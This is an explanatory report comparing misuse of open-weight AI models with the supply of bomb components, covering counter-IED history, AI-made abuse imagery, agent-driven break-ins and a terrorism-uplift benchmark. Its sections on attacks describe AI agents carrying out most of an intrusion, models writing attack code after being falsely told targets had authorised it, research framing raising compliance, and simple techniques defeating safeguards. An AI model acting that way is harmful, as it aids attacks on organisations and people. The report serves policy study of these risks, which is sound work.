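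Condra and colleagues found no similar reaction in Iraq. They suggest that what limits insurgent violence differs between conflicts. For example, local anger might help an Afghan group that is short of recruits, but not an Iraqi group that has enough fighters and lacks something else. That example is speculation, but the difference between the two countries is a reason not to apply one war's lessons to another. Rigterink also found no evidence that civilian deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan led to more attacks, whereas the Irish studies found that civilian deaths made the bombing worse. Like Rigterink, Condra and colleagues counted all violent incidents, so their result does not show whether bombings in particular increased.

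### The analysts who investigated Americans

Some of JIEDDO's efforts to learn about networks broke Pentagon rules. In 2009 a contract analyst at its intelligence centre telephoned farmers in Kandahar to ask about their crops and their views of the war. At a colleague's suggestion, she pretended to be an American college student doing research for a paper. She was uncomfortable with this and refused to continue after two days. The inspector general found that the false identity and cover story were unauthorised.

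The inspector general also found that analysts had improperly collected information on American companies and their chief executives, on Americans held hostage by extremists, and on other people in the United States. The companies did business with the Fatima Group, the Pakistani fertiliser producer, and JIEDDO's leaders wanted to find partners and shareholders who might press Fatima to cooperate. One internal paper proposed telling them that people were misusing Fatima's product to cause thousands of casualties.

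Pentagon rules required a reasonable belief that the American companies had some connection with terrorism or the bomb threat. JIEDDO had no evidence of such a connection. As of August 2012 it had not linked even Fatima to terrorism, and one of its senior analysts said a separate Defense Intelligence Agency study had found no illicit activity. A government analyst who raised concerns was told to do the work anyway. After he refused, a superior took him off the project, though he believed this was meant to protect him, not punish him.

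The other cases had more obvious public purposes but were still outside JIEDDO's authority. Its analysts helped try to recover hostages, including the soldier Bowe Bergdahl, according to Defense News' *DoD Bomb Hunters Pried Into US Firms, Citizens* (2014), but JIEDDO had no hostage-rescue mission. The analysts also researched a Marine reservist whom police had arrested near the Pentagon with suspected bomb-making materials, although the centre's job did not include domestic cases.

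JIEDDO replied that its information on the companies came from "simply internet searches", not surveillance. This makes the intrusion less serious, but the rules applied to public information too. JIEDDO also said that it had added training, procedures and spot checks and appointed its own inspector general. The acting deputy defense secretary rejected the recommendation to suspend JIEDDO's intelligence collection and ordered clearer guidance on what it was allowed to do.

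The plan to pressure Fatima made some sense, since the threat to its Indiana plant did make the company more cooperative in 2013. The inspector general does not, however, connect that threat with JIEDDO's research. A search for everyone with influence over a network can also soon reach people who have done nothing wrong, such as American investors in the manufacturer that supplies a bomb maker's dealer.

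Congress had already objected to another of JIEDDO's intelligence projects. JIEDDO gave more than $24 million to a programme that hired contractors to gather information in Afghanistan, partly about the Taliban's bomb networks. According to a leaked Pentagon report, the official who started the programme had created an unauthorised intelligence network that was used to strike militants. His lawyer called the allegations inaccurate. Congress told JIEDDO to stop funding information operations.

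### Why did attacks in Iraq fall after mid-2007?

Bomb attacks in Iraq began to fall sharply in June 2007, while JIEDDO was helping to capture or kill hundreds of suspected insurgents. The timing doesn't show that attacking the network caused the fall, because two much larger changes were also under way. A troop increase added about 30,000 soldiers, and commanders moved many troops out of large bases to protect Iraqi neighbourhoods. Sunni tribes were also revolting against al-Qaeda in Iraq, in a movement known as the Awakening.

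Biddle and colleagues tested how these two changes worked together, using 193,264 military reports of violent events and interviews with 70 officers who had served in Iraq. The key evidence concerns the Sons of Iraq, local forces that grew out of the Awakening and included many former insurgents. By the end of 2007 they had 100,000 members under contract.

The researchers compared how fast violence changed in each of 38 areas in the three months before and the three months after the Sons of Iraq started work there. They measured violence as a percentage of the area's worst month. On average, violence fell by 2.5 percentage points a month before the start and by 5.8 after it. The improvement was faster afterwards in 24 of the 38 areas.

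The researchers conclude that neither change would have been enough alone. The troop increase and the growth in Iraqi forces together added less than 15 per cent to the soldiers and police already there, which seems too little to defeat the insurgency. But the additional American troops and their new methods could protect insurgents who changed sides. Those insurgents then told the troops where to find the remaining insurgents, who then had a reason to make a deal too.

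Some of this is open to dispute. Violence did not fall faster in the other 14 areas. In *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, Minkov and Tikuisis examined the same type of military records and found that violence had generally peaked before the troop increase. This weakens the case for the extra troops more than the case for the Awakening, which began in Anbar province in autumn 2006. But in the areas where the Sons of Iraq started before August 2007, violence was still rising when they arrived, so the earlier peak can't have occurred everywhere.

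Other kinds of violence fell too, which is a good reason to think that counter-bomb work was not the main cause. Deaths of American troops from all causes dropped from 126 in May 2007 to 23 in December. Civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 a month to around 500, and many of the earlier killings had been sectarian murders, which jammers and bomb forensics would not have stopped. Politics and better security could have reduced all these kinds of violence.

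Raids on insurgent leaders are harder to rule out because they could have reduced other violence as well as bombings. Biddle and colleagues note that some observers gave these raids much of the credit, but did not test this explanation alongside the others. Shell thinks the change in relations with local people made the greatest difference, but also says the effects are hard to separate. One reason is that information from former insurgents made the raids more effective. The political change may have helped JIEDDO's analysts find the right people, and some insurgents may have changed sides because the raids had become so dangerous.

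The withdrawal of coalition troops could explain part of the later decline in bomb attacks. Attacks fell from almost 2,000 a month in 2007 to about 500 in 2010, while the number of troops fell from 182,000 in 2007 to fewer than 50,000 by early 2011. That is about 11 attacks a month for every 1,000 soldiers at the start and at least 10 at the end. The comparison is rough, because the final attack and troop figures are from different dates and many attacks were aimed at Iraqis. The withdrawal can't explain the original drop, because casualties from bombs had fallen dramatically before the troops left.

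The bombers also recovered. *Remaining and Expanding*, a study of Islamic State in Iraq, counts 1,704 explosive attacks by the group in 2011, when it was still called the Islamic State of Iraq, and 3,316 in 2013. American troops left at the end of 2011. The raids and the Awakening had greatly weakened the group, but enough members survived, or trained others, for its attacks to nearly double in two years.

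## What harm is being done with open-weight models and off-the-shelf agent tools?

People have done serious harm with open-weight models, most clearly by making sexual abuse imagery of children. But in the best-documented break-ins and violent plots, the attackers mostly used hosted models such as Claude and ChatGPT. Tests show that open-weight models can now do much of the same work. Nobody knows how often criminals use them, because developers have no record of what people do with a model on a private machine.

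### Sexual abuse imagery and fraud

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets child abuse material taken off the internet, examined one dark-web forum in 2023 and found that users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts judged almost 3,000 of them criminal under British law. Offenders used open image models, which they could run offline and train further on pictures of real victims. The charity also counted 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Better searching may explain some of that rise, but hardly all of it.

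In 2024 federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with making thousands of such images with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. The authorities learned of him from Instagram, which reported his account after he allegedly sent images to a teenage boy.

Fraud is harder to link to a particular kind of model. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of senior colleagues, but public accounts do not identify the software. The cases in AI providers' reports naturally involve their own hosted models. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans had used Claude to get remote programming jobs under false identities and then to do the work. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that scam centres had used ChatGPT for translation and for writing messages. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT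 to check for scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them.

Microsoft said it had stopped $4 billion in attempted fraud in the year to April 2025. That figure covers fraud of every kind, so it doesn't show how much AI added.

### Break-ins with AI agents

Anthropic's August 2025 report also describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's hosted programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. The agent looked for weak points, broke into networks, picked out valuable files and drafted the demands. The criminal gave it standing instructions and let it make many of the decisions.

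Three months later Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign by a Chinese state group, in which Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operations, as *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* recounts. People chose about 30 targets and stepped in for a few important decisions. Most of this was attempted harm, since only a handful of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work. The group relied mainly on free security-testing programs and put its own engineering into connecting them to Claude. Like a bomb maker, it assembled something harmful from parts that other people use lawfully.

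A hacker needs much less skill than that group had. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to hack at least 14 companies. His instructions were often vague, but Claude researched the companies' exposed systems, looked for flaws, wrote the attack code and collected the data. He told the models that the companies had authorised the work, and the models flagged only ten violations of their providers' rules in more than 1,000 sessions.

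Uren argues that the same hacker could now do this on his own machine with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model. That is plausible for routine hacking, but it is a prediction about a different model.

Attackers were still using hosted agents in late 2026. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes a campaign that got into the administrator pages of 429 websites and took records from four organisations.

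Google's threat report of November 2025 describes the clearest case of a state using an open-weight model in a cyber operation. Russian military hackers had put malware on Ukrainian computers, and the malware used a Qwen model to generate commands for collecting documents. The hackers chose the victims and built the malware, but they relied on Hugging Face's online service to run Qwen, so a company could have cut off their access. Open-weight models are often used through online services, so companies can sometimes monitor the people using them.

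In other cases the agent software is better documented than the model. Microsoft linked a China-aligned group to attacks on more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 accounts with ARTEX, an open agent framework for security testing, according to Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026). The software made about 2,900 login attempts a minute. The group broke into only some of the organisations, in some cases gaining privileged access in under three hours. The source is a machine-written summary of a newsletter, so the details need some caution.

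The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a team of agents working for someone who wanted money. The criminals in The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) also used agents to help break into systems and steal data, but kept more control by having a person approve the steps. They targeted an estimated 62 organisations, not all of which were necessarily compromised.

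### Bombings and other violent plots

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving special forces soldier, shot himself in a Cybertruck as it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven people had minor injuries. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first case he knew of on American soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given Livelsberger publicly available information and had warned him against harmful or illegal acts.

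Both statements can be true. ChatGPT may have saved Livelsberger some time, but a soldier with his training could probably have managed with a search engine.

In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The FBI said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives, but did not name the program. Prosecutors accused another man of shipping him explosive precursors. If both accounts are right, Bartkus got information from a chatbot but still needed a person to supply the materials.

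Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that works with technology companies against terrorist use of the internet, has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted a plot or attack, and links them to more than 70 deaths. These links don't show that the attacks would have failed, or killed fewer people, without AI. In Finland, for example, a 16-year-old used ChatGPT to research a stabbing, according to court records cited in SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*. A stabbing needs very little technical knowledge. A chatbot could still make one more likely by helping with the planning or encouraging the attacker, but that is much harder to establish.

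### What the counter-terrorism benchmark measured

Tech Against Terrorism launched a benchmark in July 2026 to test how readily AI models help with terrorism. Its pilot graded nearly 2,500 answers from 23 open-weight models and four hosted ones. The questions covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had identified. Testers asked each question once, without follow-up. They varied the stated reason for asking between an open wish to cause harm, no particular purpose, and research.

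About a third of the answers gave uplift, meaning they added to what a person could do by other means. To judge this, the testers had an agent run equivalent web searches to gather what a competent person would find in a similar time, then graded how much the model's answer added. For chemical, biological and similar weapons, they also had to consider whether the answer was accurate, because a confident but wrong answer doesn't help anyone.

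The models refused 57 per cent of requests outright and answered another 15 per cent after warning that the request was dangerous. When testers said a request was for research instead of for causing harm, and changed nothing else, the share that the models answered rose from 17 to 42 per cent. Models refused about 80 per cent of questions about explosives but answered roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with agents and autonomous operations. Developers seem to have trained them mainly to refuse the most obviously dangerous questions.

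Two of the open-weight models were copies deliberately altered to remove their refusals. They answered 89 and 100 per cent of requests, but they don't explain the overall result by themselves. If each model answered about the same number of questions, these two account for only 7 per cent of all answers, much less than a third.

The hosted models did not always refuse more than the open-weight ones. The two safest were Claude, which is hosted, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. But Falcon3's score applies only to unaltered copies. Tech Against Terrorism argues for controls on how open models are evaluated and distributed, rather than a ban.

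To turn an answer that gives uplift into an attack, the user still has to understand it, notice any mistakes, get the materials, make the device work and avoid arrest. The benchmark compares two sets of information but doesn't test what people can do with them. A trial that gave some volunteers a model and others only a search engine would better show how much the information helps, though most real terrorism tasks would be far too dangerous to include.

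Tech Against Terrorism treats its results as a lower bound because a user who is refused can try again. This reasoning holds for how much help the models would give, but not for the number of attacks, because almost nobody who can get these answers wants to hurt anyone.

### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Researchers usually express the gap in months. If the best open-weight model today performs like the best hosted model of last June, the gap is the time since June. Estimates come from two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and from the research group Epoch AI.

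AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover hacking ability, while CAISI (2026) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* give estimates for general ability. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports CAISI's later estimate for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026.

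| Estimate | Models and ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, general | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026, in AsiaOne | GLM-5.3, hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

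The two estimates for GLM-5.3 differ by only two or three months, but they place it on different sides of a jump in hacking ability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that was much better at hacking than its predecessors. A gap of four months would put GLM-5.3 roughly level with the best models of that April, while a gap of six or seven months would put it back with those of January or February.

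The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, or train it on the answers by accident, so the private results are probably closer to the truth. But AISI found a gap of only four or five months on its own hacking tasks.

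It also isn't clear that the gap is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed, after being between six and ten months for most of 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. At the current rate of progress, four months is a large difference in ability, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

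A model's cost matters as well as its ability, because a cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that tasks both models always solved cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, tasks cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

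### Recent Chinese models in hacking tests

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from that February. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, did better. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of both models on 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent.

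These scores include partial progress towards an attack. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capability. An ordinary customer would get less help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so its lower score may be closer to what a criminal would get.

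Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August after delaying it two weeks for more safety tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne reports that the security firm Irregular ran the model through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, a record for an open-weight model in Irregular's tests, and refused none. OpenAI's hosted GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

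Anthropic's tests make GLM-5.3 look closer to the frontier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the model produced a working attack in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time and failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous. However, CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and Irregular found that it refused nothing, which supports the researchers' view of its safeguards.

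The most worrying test involved up-to-date software. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack six recent releases of the Firefox browser. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, publishes the code for its security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from these fixes and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers did not attack anybody, and a criminal would still have to bring victims to the page before they received the update, but this is much closer to a usable attack than a good score on old flaws.

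### Why the record favours cases with hosted models

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft can look for misuse on their own services, so their reports are mostly about their own customers. Someone who runs a model at home has no account for a company to review. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, explains that this activity goes unrecorded and that users can disable watermarks, the hidden signals meant to identify a model's output. Even lawful use is difficult to count. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is "hard to track".

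Known cases could greatly overstate hosted models' share of misuse. Suppose criminals carry out 100 operations with hosted models and 100 with private copies of open-weight ones. If providers catch 30 of the hosted operations and investigators happen to find two of the others, hosted models will account for 30 of the 32 known cases, or 94 per cent, when their true share is half. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the record can't be corrected for them.

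Attackers' mistakes provide a less biased sample. Researchers learned about the hacker in Addis Ababa from files he kept on a computer he had broken into, and the ransomware affiliates left their own systems exposed. This evidence can show which tools an attacker used, whether or not a provider was watching. It still covers only careless attackers, who may choose different tools from careful ones. The investigators who traced Islamic State's bomb parts had a similar problem, because they could examine only what the group had left behind.

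The bias matters less for estimates of total harm, because a company notices a ransom demand even if nobody finds out which model helped write the attack. This gives some weight to an argument by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he repeats his earlier claim that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made people fear Mythos, and that there was little public evidence of much change more than a month after its release. If open-weight models had begun to cripple hospitals and power companies, people would have noticed.

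But a month is a short wait, since serious break-ins can take months to discover. Lambert had become less confident by the end of October, after a rush of newly disclosed flaws in widely used software. He still largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it", and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive repairs to come.

Attackers soon exploited one of those flaws, PHP2Shell, which affects a programming language behind many websites. A group with suspected links to China used AI to help take over 25 servers, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes a break-in at a European government body with signs that the attackers used an AI agent. Such signs can show that attackers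 used an agent without showing whether its model was open-weight or hosted, so they don't establish whether releasing GLM-5.3 made these attacks more common.

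## How far does an AI model resemble a bomb component?

An open-weight model resembles a bomb component in that most people use it lawfully and an attacker can often switch to another one. The main differences are that anyone can copy a model for almost nothing and keep using it, while only a few organisations can train a leading one. Controls on models are therefore much weaker than controls on chemicals once a model is released, but they may be stronger before then.

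A model most closely resembles a precursor such as fertiliser. Agent tooling is more like the switch and the battery, because it is cheap and interchangeable.

| Property | Precursor | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Someone has to make and ship every sack | Almost nothing |
| Does use consume it? | Yes | No |
| Recall after release | Police can seize unused stock, and governments can buy it back | Practically impossible |
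| Physical traces | Residue, packaging, lot numbers, fingerprints | None, though an attack may leave digital traces |
| Danger to the builder | Can injure or kill | Almost no physical danger |
| Skill needed | The builder must supply it | The model supplies part of it |
| Number of producers | Many, though sometimes few in one region | Few for leading models |
| Ease of substitution | Varies, and the replacement may work less well | Usually easy, often with some loss of ability |
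| Usefulness to defenders | Very little | Considerable in computer security |

### One download, many attacks

A bomb maker who has used up a sack of fertiliser must buy another, and each purchase gives a seller or the police a new chance to notice. Suppose every purchase carries a 10 per cent chance of exposure. Someone who buys separately for ten bombs then has a 65 per cent chance of being exposed. Someone who downloads a model runs the risk only once, so it stays at 10 per cent however many attacks the model helps with.

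Real buyers of bomb components can reduce their risk by stocking up, but a large order may itself look suspicious, like the phone dealer's six tonnes of paste. A single download of a popular AI model does not stand out among millions a month.

Controlling a chemical late can still do some good because existing stocks run out, but a late control on a model leaves every copy working. Licence terms do little to help. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

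The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that a developer can still slow a model's spread by halting downloads and make it obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. The replacement should attract ordinary users, who mostly want a better model, but someone who wants the harmful ability has a good reason to keep the old copy.

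### Models age, but only for some purposes

A downloaded model does not get worse, but it falls behind as other models improve. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best hosted models when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

A model's age matters most where defenders are improving too. If they use newer models to find and fix flaws, an old model will have fewer left to exploit. However, some organisations install fixes late, and an old model can use information about newly discovered flaws. Age matters much less for sexual abuse imagery, because a model that could make it two years ago still can. It also matters less for many scams, because they rely on human trust, which software updates don't change.

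Misusers who do need the latest abilities have to go back to a producer. Sharma (2026) similarly argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that countries that adopt Chinese models can keep the weights forever but depend on China for the next release.

China may use that power. In July officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through a programming interface. Foreigners might then be able to use a new Chinese model as a hosted service but not download it. They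 would still have GLM-5.3, whereas Afghan bomb makers had only their remaining stocks when Fatima stopped selling fertiliser near the border.

### Few producers, but one release is enough

Leading models come from far fewer places than chemicals do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, a typical size for work on leading models, costs three to five billion dollars and needs about 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

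*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) rates AI's barriers to entry as low, and lower than those for chemical and biological weapons. The barriers are low for people who download and adapt models, but not for the companies that train the best ones. A government that wants to focus on a small number of organisations therefore has to act before a model's weights are public.

Keeping model weights private works only if nearly every AI company does it. If nine out of ten fertiliser companies tightened their sales, the tenth could sell only what its factories produced, whereas one AI company could supply the whole world with a single upload even if the other nine kept their weights private.

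Partial cooperation would still gain some time. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the proprietary frontier, according to Raschka, so it trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months. People who could download American models but not Chinese ones would have been set back by roughly those three months. This short delay is based on general ability, so the delay for a particular kind of misuse could be longer or shorter.

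### The model brings some of the skill

In one respect, a model is more like a bomb maker than an ingredient such as fertiliser. It can supply some of the expertise for an attack as well as do some of the work, as it did for the hacker in Addis Ababa who gave vague instructions.

AI models weaken one of the better arguments for going after networks, that skilled members are hard to replace. Arresting a hacker removes that hacker's own skill, but anyone else with the same model can still use all of its capabilities.

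Running a model well takes some skill and money too. In a developer survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Respondents complained of high computing or infrastructure costs (27 per cent) and difficulties with deployment, hosting or scaling (23 per cent). These problems may hinder a criminal less than a business, because a criminal may need only one copy that works some of the time rather than a reliable service for customers. Hardware is a more general limit. On a general index, the best model that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the overall leader, while the best that runs on one server scored ten points below.

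Mistakes are also less dangerous for attackers who use AI. Homemade explosives sometimes kill the people who mix them, while an agent that fails to break into a computer can try again, though repeated failures may alert the target.

Investigators have less to work with after an AI model is misused than after a bombing. They can sometimes identify a model by studying its weights or looking for a hidden mark in them, which the UK AI Security Institute compares to fingerprinting, but misusers can evade these methods with some effort. Even a correct match, like a lot number, shows where the model came from but not who ran it. Conflict Armament Research could ask each company who had bought its goods, but the developer of a freely downloadable model usually has no list of who downloaded it.

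### Whom does withholding a model delay?

A security team can use an AI model to find a flaw and fix it before anyone exploits it, whereas police can't use fertiliser to stop a bomb. Withholding a model therefore weakens security in a way that withholding a chemical mostly doesn't.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this drawback by comparing how quickly different groups could get an adequate substitute. Sophisticated attackers might steal a model, use a foreign release or buy access through an intermediary. Small organisations that need to defend themselves often lack those options. In the paper's baseline, sophisticated attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute, while defenders wait 1.43 years.

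In the mathematical model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, so the probability of still having none after *t* years is e<sup>−λt</sup>. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 39 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would still have no substitute, so releasing the AI model then would help a larger share of the defenders.

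Withholding a model is most useful against people with few alternatives. Opportunistic attackers may have almost no other way to get the ability it provides, so nearly all of them would gain from its release. They are more like a teenager acting alone than like the IRA, which could find substitutes for gelignite.

The rates are assumptions, and each of the four release policies that Commey compares is best under some of them. The best policy also depends on what the model can do. Defenders gain a lot from a model that finds software flaws, but it is hard to see what they would gain from one that makes sexual abuse images.

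### Harms that still need something from the physical world

Some harms need only a computer. An offender can make abuse imagery on a private machine, and others may have no chance to notice until the offender shares it. A network break-in also happens entirely on computers, but some of them belong to the victim, who may detect it. Fraud and ransom demands usually need a payment, so a bank or a suspicious employee can still stop them.

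Chemical, biological and explosive attacks need materials, and often equipment and practical skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that novices can find and understand relevant information faster with AI than with internet searches. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

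An AI model that only answers questions does not supply physical materials, however good its answers are. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that the distinctive danger comes when one automated system combines knowledge, planning, purchasing and physical work. Its recommendations include limits on purchases by AI systems and screening by materials suppliers.

The lessons about precursors apply almost unchanged to these attacks, because the model is closer to an instruction manual than an ingredient, and the attacker still needs the ingredients. A shop could have reported the suspicious purchase in Germany regardless of whether the buyer had learned about explosives from a friend, a website or a chatbot.

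### Is AI too general to compare with a weapon?

The strongest objection to this approach is that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that treating it like a weapon leads to bad policy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* identifies three differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI has far more uses. It has no ingredient like enriched uranium that a few countries can keep from everyone else. Its value also rises gradually with performance, whereas even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. The article warns that the nuclear comparison makes people expect too much from controls and diverts effort from standards for particular uses.

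Bomb precursors are general-purpose too. In 2011 a Norwegian extremist obtained ammonium nitrate by pretending to need it for farming and used it in a bomb that killed eight people in Oslo, according to the National Academies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers chemicals and factories with legitimate uses, so general usefulness does not rule out control.

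The reply is right about that, but it understates how much more general AI is than a bomb component. A farmer can often switch to another fertiliser, and a government can restrict a chemical above a concentration that few households need. It is much harder to set such a limit on a model, because it uses the same abilities to find a flaw for an attacker and for a security team. Copies of a model are also harder to inspect than a chemical plant because they can be anywhere.

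The objection weakens the bomb comparison less than the nuclear one. Bomb precursors also have many uses, and for most of them no small group of suppliers could cut everyone off. The history of IEDs gives no reason to expect complete control. Because AI's value is a matter of degree, an attacker with an older model is often less capable, which strengthens the case for delay. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can buy time and asks what governments should do with that time.

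But the objection is right that comparing AI to bombs can mislead. The comparison draws attention to spectacular attacks, although the clearest harm from open-weight models so far is sexual abuse imagery. It can also make AI's benefits seem secondary. The comparison works best for a specific ability and a specific harm, and it is a poor basis for regulating AI as a whole.

### Encryption, hacking tools and printed guns

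Other comparisons capture some features of AI better than bombs do. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) likens AI to encryption software because both run on ordinary hardware, have many lawful uses and can protect people as well as harm them. Encryption therefore better shows what defenders lose when a technology is restricted. But it only hides information, while an AI agent can plan and carry out an attack. Hacking tools are more like AI agents in this way, and security teams use them too, but each tool usually does a much narrower job. According to AI Brief's *TechCrunch compares Mythos export controls to the Crypto Wars* (2026), past restrictions on encryption and spyware often failed or pushed the activity elsewhere. Printed guns are the best comparison for harms that start with a free file and end in the physical world. The maker still needs a printer, raw material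 and ammunition, as the digital rights group EFF explains, and 3D Printing Industry notes that a slight change to a file can get it past software that looks for known gun parts. But gun files have very few lawful uses, so they are a poor guide to what would be lost by restricting AI. Bombs are the best of these comparisons for studying how attackers combine ordinary parts from several suppliers and adapt when one part becomes hard to get.

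## Which parts of the AI supply chain can still be restricted?

The two strongest controls left are for developers to withhold a model's weights and for suppliers to refuse to sell the physical materials that some attacks need. Removing dangerous information from the training data also helps, but someone who has that information can often train the model on it cheaply. Companies that host models, rent out computers, list plug-ins or process payments can make misuse less convenient, but attackers can usually go elsewhere.

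| Part of the chain | Who controls it | What a control does | What an attacker can use instead | What lawful users lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer | Keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model | Documents, web searches or further training | Some help with neighbouring subjects |
| Release of weights | The developer | Keeps the model on the provider's computers | Another company's open-weight model | Privacy, customisation and independent research |
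| Model-hosting sites | Companies such as Hugging Face | Makes a model harder to find and download | Another site, or a copy under a new name | Altered models with legitimate uses |
| Rented computing | Cloud companies | Identifies customers and turns some away | A foreign provider, private hardware or a smaller model | Privacy and quick access |
| Plug-in registries | Whoever runs the registry | Removes harmful plug-ins | Code from elsewhere, or code that the model writes | Some security-testing tools |
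| Payment services | Banks and card companies | Cuts off a site's income | Cryptocurrency or free tools | Lawful businesses that look risky |
| DNA synthesis | The companies that make DNA to order | Checks the order and the customer | A company that does not check | Time and some confidentiality |

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

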